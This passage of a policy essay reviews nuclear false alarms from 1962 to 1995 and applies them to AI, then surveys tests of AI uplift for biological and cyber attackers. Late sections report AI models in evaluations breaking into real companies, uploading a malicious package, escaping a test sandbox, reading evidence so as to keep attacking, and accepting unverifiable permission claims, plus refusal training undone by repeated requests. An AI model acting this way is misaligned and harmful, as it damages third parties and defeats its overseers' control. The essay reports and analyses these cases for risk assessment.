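The Perry World House essays contain two other ideas. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the dangerous period is when nobody knows what rivals have. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners, and competitors in a hurry seldom publish their results. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets. The cartel could move some AI out of the most dangerous part of Jervis's table, but it would do little about a recursion, because an AI that does research for a civilian laboratory can do the same research for an army.

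## The historical record: nuclear near-misses and failed communication

Anyone who threatens a rival's AI programme relies on frightened governments to discover a mistake before they act on it. Nuclear history is the best-documented test of whether they do. In each of the five cases below, somebody with nuclear weapons believed, or is said to have believed, that an attack might be coming or had already begun. They were wrong every time, and nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Scholars still disagree about how much this was due to good safeguards and how much to luck.

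### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. His letter took about twelve hours to get through the embassy, the translators and the telegraph. Before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that American missiles leave Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought hardliners had overruled Khrushchev, but he had decided himself to ask for more. Kennedy answered the first letter, and his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance because another letter would have been too slow. The two governments set up a hotline the following year.

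The leaders had days to clear up misunderstandings, but the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 had far less time. On 27 October American warships found it near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but crew members later said it never reached them. They had heard nothing from Moscow for days. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo.

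The submarine's batteries were running down, and the captain mistook the practice charges for real ones and thought war might have started. In the best-known account, he ordered his crew to use the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who was aboard, refused and persuaded the captain to surface. This account depends on crew members' memories decades later, which differ on how close the captain came to firing.

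### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket motors at launch, and minutes later radars on the ground track the missile itself. In 1979 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed the data in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of response. Duty officers confer first. If they see a possible threat, more senior officers join them. If the threat persists, the president joins too, but nobody had ever called a conference at that level when the report appeared.

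On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles launched from Soviet submarines. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern was unmistakably that of an all-out attack. It came from software designed to simulate such an attack for testing NORAD's computers, which had got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

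The satellites and radars revealed the error because they were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers outside NORAD noticed the contradiction within a minute. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this in a memorandum that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, prepared for President Carter. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. In the meantime, ten fighters and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had taken off, but the president was not on board.

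Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. But Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also describes warnings to missile crews. Brown was writing in secret to his own president within two weeks of the event, which makes his account more credible, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

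A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the false alarms of the following summer. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May 1980 the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June it showed two, then 200, and within two minutes bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's own screens took their data by another route, so NORAD could not see the false warning it was sending.

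According to Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's display remained clear for twelve minutes and then showed 200 missiles. Soon it showed 220 more, all of which had supposedly landed already. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no sense and each command post was seeing something different. The conference of senior officers ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than a missile takes to fly from the Soviet Union. Engineers installed a software fix, but it failed to prevent another false warning three days later.

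Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that his military assistant, Colonel William Odom, telephoned him at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated these calls to November 1979, but Kimball, who revised his essay after new documents appeared, dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems likelier, since that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. and the numbers roughly match those on the displays. If so, the alarm reached the White House before the duty officers' doubts did, although Brown told Carter that the officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

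The two governments also handled the aftermath badly. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans took almost three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He also told his superiors that such alarms were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

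### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet authorities had been sure it was a spy plane. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket motors, and gave a false warning that American missiles had been launched. Soviet commanders had at most 25 minutes before the reported missiles would land.

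Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Kimball writes that Petrov defied protocol by refusing to pass on the alert, and The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with averting "a panicked retaliation".

The historian Simon Miles gives a different account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. In his version, Petrov immediately dismissed the alarm and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement, so someone must have told them about it. Miles argues that commanders who truly expected an American attack would have challenged Petrov. They may also have doubted a satellite system that was only a year old. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, remarked that American computers often reported geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet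 computers should be distrusted too. In either case, the Soviet Union was safer because its officers did not believe the computer's warning.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet leaders supposedly considered striking first because they feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The story comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found the telegram in the archives.

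For years, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had only been posturing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House, disagreed. After more than 75 interviews, it concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

Miles drew on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that the scare never happened. The exercise took place every year, and East German officers knew the script beforehand. The East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise turned nuclear and a real attack would have been easiest to hide. A first strike required the Politburo's approval, but when the Politburo met the following week, it discussed domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the matter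 had never come to his attention.

The evidence on the other side concerns the armed forces more than their leaders. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran US Air Force intelligence in Europe during the exercise, wrote in 1989 that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* quotes documents that describe orders to arm one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment with nuclear bombs, ready to leave within 30 minutes. NATO had also changed the format of its nuclear messages in 1983, and for the first time its forces had simulated moving step by step from normal readiness to general alert. In a February 1984 analysis, the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for a real attack.

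The US government published Perroots's account in February 2021. A month later, Miles (2021) still considered the scare a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the State Department has since deleted the account from its official history, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix. The Archive has republished the pages.

Miles's account of the Politburo and Perroots's account of the 4th Air Army are both persuasive, and they are compatible, because air crews can load bombs as a precaution while their government discusses the economy. The danger would then have been in the American response. Perroots recommended no matching alert, and later wondered what would have happened if he had. Two CIA officials conceded that another officer in his place might have recommended one, with "serious escalatory consequences". That would have been the spiral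 Schelling described, in which each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of a threat.

The Soviet Union also failed to get across its fear of an attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made watching for a nuclear strike its main objective. Gordievsky's reports of Soviet anxiety reached President Reagan in 1983. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that Reagan thought the Russians were either paranoid or pretending, and that neither called for a response. Reagan's diary gives a different impression, as he wrote on 18 November that somebody ought to tell the Soviets that nobody intended to attack them.

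### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews it looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps a single shot meant to blind Russia's defences before a larger attack. They had about ten minutes to decide how to respond. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. The crews kept tracking the rocket and found it was heading away from Russia.

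Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. How dangerous the episode was is harder to judge. The Cold War was over, and a war was unlikely to start with a single rocket. Much of the drama in the story comes from Yeltsin's own statement, made during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to remind people of his power.

### Four kinds of failure

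These cases involve four different failures of information, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| What failed | Where it happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A false signal | The test software of 1979, the chip of 1980 and the Soviet satellites of 1983 | A second sensor that works on a different principle, and time to consult it |
| A true message that was not delivered | The American signalling instructions of 1962 and Norway's notice of 1995 | Confirmation from the crew that needs the message, not just from its government |
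| A message that was disbelieved | Brezhnev's complaint of 1979 and the reports of Soviet fear in 1983 | Regular contact before a crisis, so that each side can recognise real alarm |
| Subordinates cut off from command | Submarine B-59 | Orders or locks that prevent firing without contact |

Better sensors would have helped only with the false signals. In 1995 the Russian radar correctly detected a rocket launch, and the information its operators lacked was already on paper in Moscow. A perfect hydrophone on B-59 would have confirmed the explosions around the submarine without showing why they were being set off.

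Fixing one failure can also make another worse. After the alarms of 1980, Brown worried that people used to false warnings would ignore a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if faulty data had come just before it. A lock that stops a cut-off crew from firing without permission also stops them from retaliating after an enemy has destroyed their government. The Soviet Union addressed this problem in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If nuclear bombs had gone off and the leadership had stopped communicating, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles.

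### Safeguards or luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two views of accidents against the history of American nuclear weapons. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in his theory of "normal accidents" that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Other scholars had found that organisations such as aircraft carriers operate dangerous technology with very few accidents, which they put down to training, backup systems and a willingness to learn. Sagan found more support for Perrow's view.

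One of his cases shows how a safeguard can itself create danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no drills, so they believed a war was starting. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

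Sagan also doubted that the organisations learned much from their mistakes. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. The report was a false alarm, caused by a test tape that was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 NORAD was still testing its software on a computer connected to the live system.

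Officials, however, took such events as evidence that the safeguards worked. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected its errors before they could cascade, and he found the episode reassuring overall. In June 1980, people noticed that the machines had failed, and the bombers stayed on the ground. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war.

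The officials have the better case about those nights. A launch would have required several more steps, and the officers who had to decide on the first already disbelieved the displays. But the evidence also supports Sagan's argument about learning. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that its computers might send false data two or three times a year, and nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

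Sagan's main reply was that the same error could have ended worse on another day. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine missiles, and one appeared to follow a path odd enough that senior American officers conferred about it. If the chip had failed during that test, the satellites would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, added that American war plans had begun to include launching before enemy missiles landed, which left less time to find an error.

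Kimball thinks the world was lucky. The shooting down of the Korean airliner supports him, since Soviet forces failed to correct a false identification only weeks before Petrov corrected one. But luck and good judgement are hard to separate. It was lucky that Arkhipov was aboard B-59 and not another submarine, but he still had to decide to refuse.

### Why the list gives no probability

An estimate of the risk of nuclear war based on counting near-misses depends almost entirely on which events are counted. If five near-misses passed without a war, and each carried the same independent risk, that risk could have been as high as 45 per cent before the chance of avoiding war fell below one in twenty, the usual statistical threshold for a surprising result. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. If those are the near-misses,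 the limit falls to 2 per cent each. Including the 3,703 routine conferences as well lowers it to below 0.1 per cent.

Another approach is to multiply the rate of alarms by the chance of each later step towards war. Senior officers met four times in those eighteen months to assess a threat, or about 2.7 times a year. Suppose one such alarm in ten would convince the president that the threat was real, and he would then launch one time in ten. The risk would be 2.7 per cent a year. If both chances were one in a thousand, it would be less than three in a million a year. Nobody can say which estimate is closer, because none of those alarms reached the president's conference.

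Alarms were more dangerous in a crisis, because the same signal is more convincing then, as the earlier calculation showed. Suppose serious alarms came 2.7 times a year for forty years, and the superpowers spent two weeks of every decade in a grave crisis. On average, only 0.4 of an alarm would fall within those eight weeks. A long record of harmless alarms in quiet times is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an alarm came during a crisis.

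The list is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added a personal account of another false alarm, in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile launched off Oregon. Odom wrote that he had wondered how to use his last four or five minutes. The United States has declassified many papers on such incidents and China hardly any, so a count by country would mostly reflect how open each government is.

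Finally, if one of these events had led to a full nuclear war, few historians would have been left to record it. People who can read such a list will therefore find that every event on it ended without one, whether the risk was large or tiny. The record can show how warnings fail and which checks caught the failures, but it cannot show how likely a nuclear war was.

### From missiles to AI

The comparison with AI is strongest where people have to judge a machine's warning quickly. Brzezinski thought that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, asked in *Army of None* (2018) what a machine would have done in Petrov's place, and answered that it would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. Current models are less rigid. A model might well infer that five missiles are too few to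 start a war, but it would have to do so reliably in a situation unlike any in its training data.

In the early 1980s the Soviet KGB and its allies began RYaN, a project to build a computer that would warn of a coming nuclear attack by weighing signs such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. They did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. The American advisory board thought RYaN had fed Soviet fears in 1983, because anxious leaders demanded reports and the reports made them more anxious. Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project at the time and that few professionals trusted it. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief considered it a burdensome waste of time.

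An intelligence service could now build a far better RYaN in months, and its officers would have more reason to trust it. The Arms Control Association's warning about false confidence applies here, as does the case of the Chinese ship. Gordievsky said KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and a model summarising such reports could easily leave out the doubts. Mazarr expects rivals in an AI race to watch each other closely, which would give a new RYaN plenty of material.

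Sagan's concern about tests and live systems carries over too, as the escape of OpenAI's model from its test environment showed.

One of the main differences between AI and the older warning systems is that AI models can be copied. In June 1980, officers recognised the error partly because each command post saw different numbers. If every post relied on a copy of the same AI model, their alarms would not be independent, and officers could lose that clue. The old system also kept the raw sensor readings next to the computer's output, so officers could check one against the other. An AI assistant that merges everything into a single assessment removes that check unless its designers keep the raw readings available.

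The number of actors also differs. Two governments controlled nearly all the weapons in these five cases, and each knew whom to call. A criminal group with an open-weight model has no diplomats to contact, and a government that receives a call about an attack may truthfully say that it knows nothing. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) suggests that the Petrov case may reveal more about stability in a crisis than Able Archer does. Even in that case, Petrov had only one country to suspect.

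Attacks with AI are also harder to trace than missile launches, and suspicion of one can last much longer. A missile has a launch point and a path, and officials know within about half an hour whether it has landed. An attack on computers may come through a rented server in a third country, and investigators may need weeks to decide who was behind it or whether the fault was an accident. Officials would have time to talk during those weeks, which Petrov never had, but their fear could also grow. A mistaken response would usually do less harm than a nuclear launch, and engineers could often repair the damage, so leaders might be readier to respond before they are sure.

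## Tests of how much AI helps a non-state attacker

Criminal gangs and extremist cells can already download capable AI models, but this does not show how much more dangerous the models would make them. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report as pointing to "new evidence" of risks from AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Most of that evidence comes from experiments, and it is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

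### How researchers measure uplift

Giving the same exam to a model and to human experts is cheaper than running an uplift trial with volunteers. For hacking, researchers can also have an AI agent attack a practice network of simulated machines and measure how far it gets.

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | Whether a model can answer an expert's question | Whether a novice would know what to ask, and could act on the answer |
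| Trial with people | What people achieve with AI that they could not achieve without it | Finding materials, setting up a laboratory and working in secret |
| Practice network | Whether an agent can carry out an attack by itself | Defenders who respond, and the police |

The trials leave out the risk of arrest, which matters a great deal. A volunteer picks materials from a list without being asked why, whereas a terrorist has to buy them, hide the work and trust any accomplices.

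Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of mastering the laboratory work, a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 50 per cent chance of avoiding arrest. The overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. If AI doubles the chance of mastering the laboratory work, the overall chance rises to 1 per cent. A trial would correctly show that AI had doubled success in the laboratory, but the attack would still almost certainly fail. The danger to the public also depends on how many people try, which none of these methods measures.

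### Exam scores in virology

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Virologists score about 22 per cent, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any help except AI or colleagues.

The marking explains much of this. Each question lists several statements, and a candidate must pick all the true ones and no others. Someone with a 75 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly would get a five-statement question right only 24 per cent of the time.

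A leading model had already beaten 94 per cent of the virologists by 2025. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in April 2026. The company's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for its newer model, Mythos 5.1, reports that it scored 58 per cent in September. The models are clearly ahead of the experts, but the raw scores overstate their lead. If every question had five statements, a score of 58 per cent would mean judging about nine statements in ten correctly, compared with about three in four for the experts.

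Small differences between models' scores mean very little. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Mythos 5 to four points behind.

### Novices at a screen and at the bench

Early studies mostly tested planning on paper. A RAND exercise in 2024, for example, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a chatbot, but the models it used are long out of date.

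Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. The study used AI models from around mid-2025. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one longer task each. On the virology test, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. With AI, they beat the experts on that test and on two of the three other sets for which expert scores existed.

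In one study, AI greatly improved novices' accuracy, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the study, write that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones.

Several of the models did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, and in a laboratory such a mistake could waste weeks.

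The largest public laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, with the AI companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

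Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, too few to measure AI's effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

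A modest benefit could still matter if it applied at every stage. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of five stages has a 3 per cent chance of passing them all. Multiplying each chance by 1.4, to 70 per cent, raises the overall chance to 17 per cent. The trial could not show whether gains build up like this, because participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and more of its members got started. A determined attacker could also continue for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

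### Why good answers did not become good results

The experts who write exam questions use the right technical terms and include the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to give the model, or notice that its answer is wrong. In the trial, people with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate because the models often recommended the wrong items.

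Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI less helpful, while the other group became surer that it would have helped them.

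Experts had expected growing cells to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half the novices managed it with only the internet. The need for hands-on skill is evidently a weaker barrier to some lab tasks than experts thought, whether or not AI is involved.

This is worrying because biology has few other barriers as strong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts biology with nuclear weapons, which governments can control by restricting fissile material. Biological threats start from substances abundant in nature, so skill is one of the main barriers for novices. Machines may eventually supply some of that skill. SecureBio, which helped to create the virology test, describes a set of tasks in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that includes writing code for a laboratory robot.

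### What the AI companies found

AI companies run their own trials before releasing a model, often with people who know much more than a novice. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and the ten using the older Opus 4.6 model made 6.6. A control group of six with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

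The newer model cut errors by about a third, but even the best procedure contained two critical errors and would not have worked. A skilled person might find and correct some of the errors at the bench, but Anthropic stresses that even a perfect procedure would be hard for experts to carry out. The groups were also small. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using its successor, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

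By September, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help someone with, say, a science degree make a known biological or chemical weapon. It called this a cautious assumption because it found the question hard to settle. Anthropic was more confident that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

One exercise suggests that this second barrier is weakening too. Five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, the exercise had only five teams, included no team without AI for comparison,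 and required only a plan, not laboratory work.

Expert reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that some quantities it gave were wrong by a factor of ten and others were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes, while others carried them forward. One reviewer of Mythos Preview had warned that a model may seem most helpful outside a user's own field partly because the user can't see its errors there.

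For now, AI probably helps a trained biologist more than a beginner, which makes a disaffected graduate student a greater worry than an extremist with no laboratory experience. But the bench trial used models from mid-2025, and researchers need to repeat it with current ones before governments are much reassured by its results.

### Hacking tests

The gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it is smaller in hacking, because an AI agent can do the work itself. AISI measures the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability.

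*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time an expert would need, is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. AISI had limited how much text the models could process, and without that limit they succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate the length of task they could complete.

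AISI also tests models on practice networks. One imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

An attacker can try again after failing on such a network, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. In a real company, each failure gives somebody another chance to notice the attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which includes some defences, finds that current agents can complete a fair number of realistic attacks. But they also miss ways in, perform differently from one run to the next, touch decoys set up to catch intruders and leave warning signs behind.

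By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking on the company's own scale of danger (OpenAI, 2026). It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It did less well when it had to find the flaws itself. The security firm Irregular tested it on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest, but found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. A perfect test score therefore overstates what a model can do in hacking, as it does in biology, but by much less.

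These tests measure what an agent can do alone, so they don't directly measure how much it helps a person. A novice who could not have begun such an attack gains nearly everything the agent can do, while a professional mainly saves time.

### When the tests reached real companies

In 2026, models under test broke into real organisations, which gave researchers some evidence from outside simulations. Anthropic has described four such incidents. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. It was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

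In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional company in the test. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), 15 systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped after identifying the target as real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

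The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no human guided them. In the first three incidents, the models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. When Anthropic published its first account in July, it had reached two of the three organisations in those incidents, and neither had noticed anything. This counts against Maschmeyer's view that automated attacks are easy to detect, since most firms, unlike Hugging Face, do not have AI agents watching their networks.

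These incidents show that an agent can break into a poorly defended organisation by itself. They do not provide a success rate, because nobody had the models attack the same real target many times under the same conditions. The models also did not have to choose a valuable victim, collect a ransom or avoid prison. Such an agent would be less useful to a spy who needs one particular ministry's files than to a criminal who is willing to rob whichever of 9,000 targets has the weakest password.

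OpenAI's models showed greater skill when they broke into Hugging Face, because they first escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In a separate case in August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was not a configuration mistake.

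In July, Anthropic thought the models in its own incidents had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to misread evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when given unmistakable proof.

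Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it cannot check. This matters for deliberate misuse because a criminal can tell a model that the target is a test or that the owner has agreed.

### Safeguards, and files that nobody can recall

The models in Anthropic's four incidents ran without the filters the company puts on its public products. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5, its public model at the time, would have blocked the three incidents it has studied closely. It now sells the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks much work in biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. The company admits the public version also blocks some harmless requests.

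It is hard to say how well such filters stop a determined person. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of the people using AI in their study gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly worked. But people who never met a refusal would also have shown no difficulty, and at least the virology questions avoided explicitly hazardous material. The figure shows that filters did not get in the way of this kind of question in 2025, but they might still have blocked a request for a weapon.

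Meta says its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of requests about biological weapons. If each rewording of a request had an independent 2 per cent chance of being answered, someone who tried 50 rewordings would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. But when the model runs on Meta's own servers, the company could notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

Nobody can do that once an open-weight model is on someone else's computer. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which AISI notes users can often undo. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply.

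Open-weight models are also cheap. A full attempt on AISI's practice company cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

These models trail the leaders in hacking by about half a year, but the gap depends heavily on the task. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose maker, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights within days. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the attack on the practice company once in ten attempts, three months after April's closed models had brought a jump in ability. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, the leading models achieved the most serious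 kind of break-in for about 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

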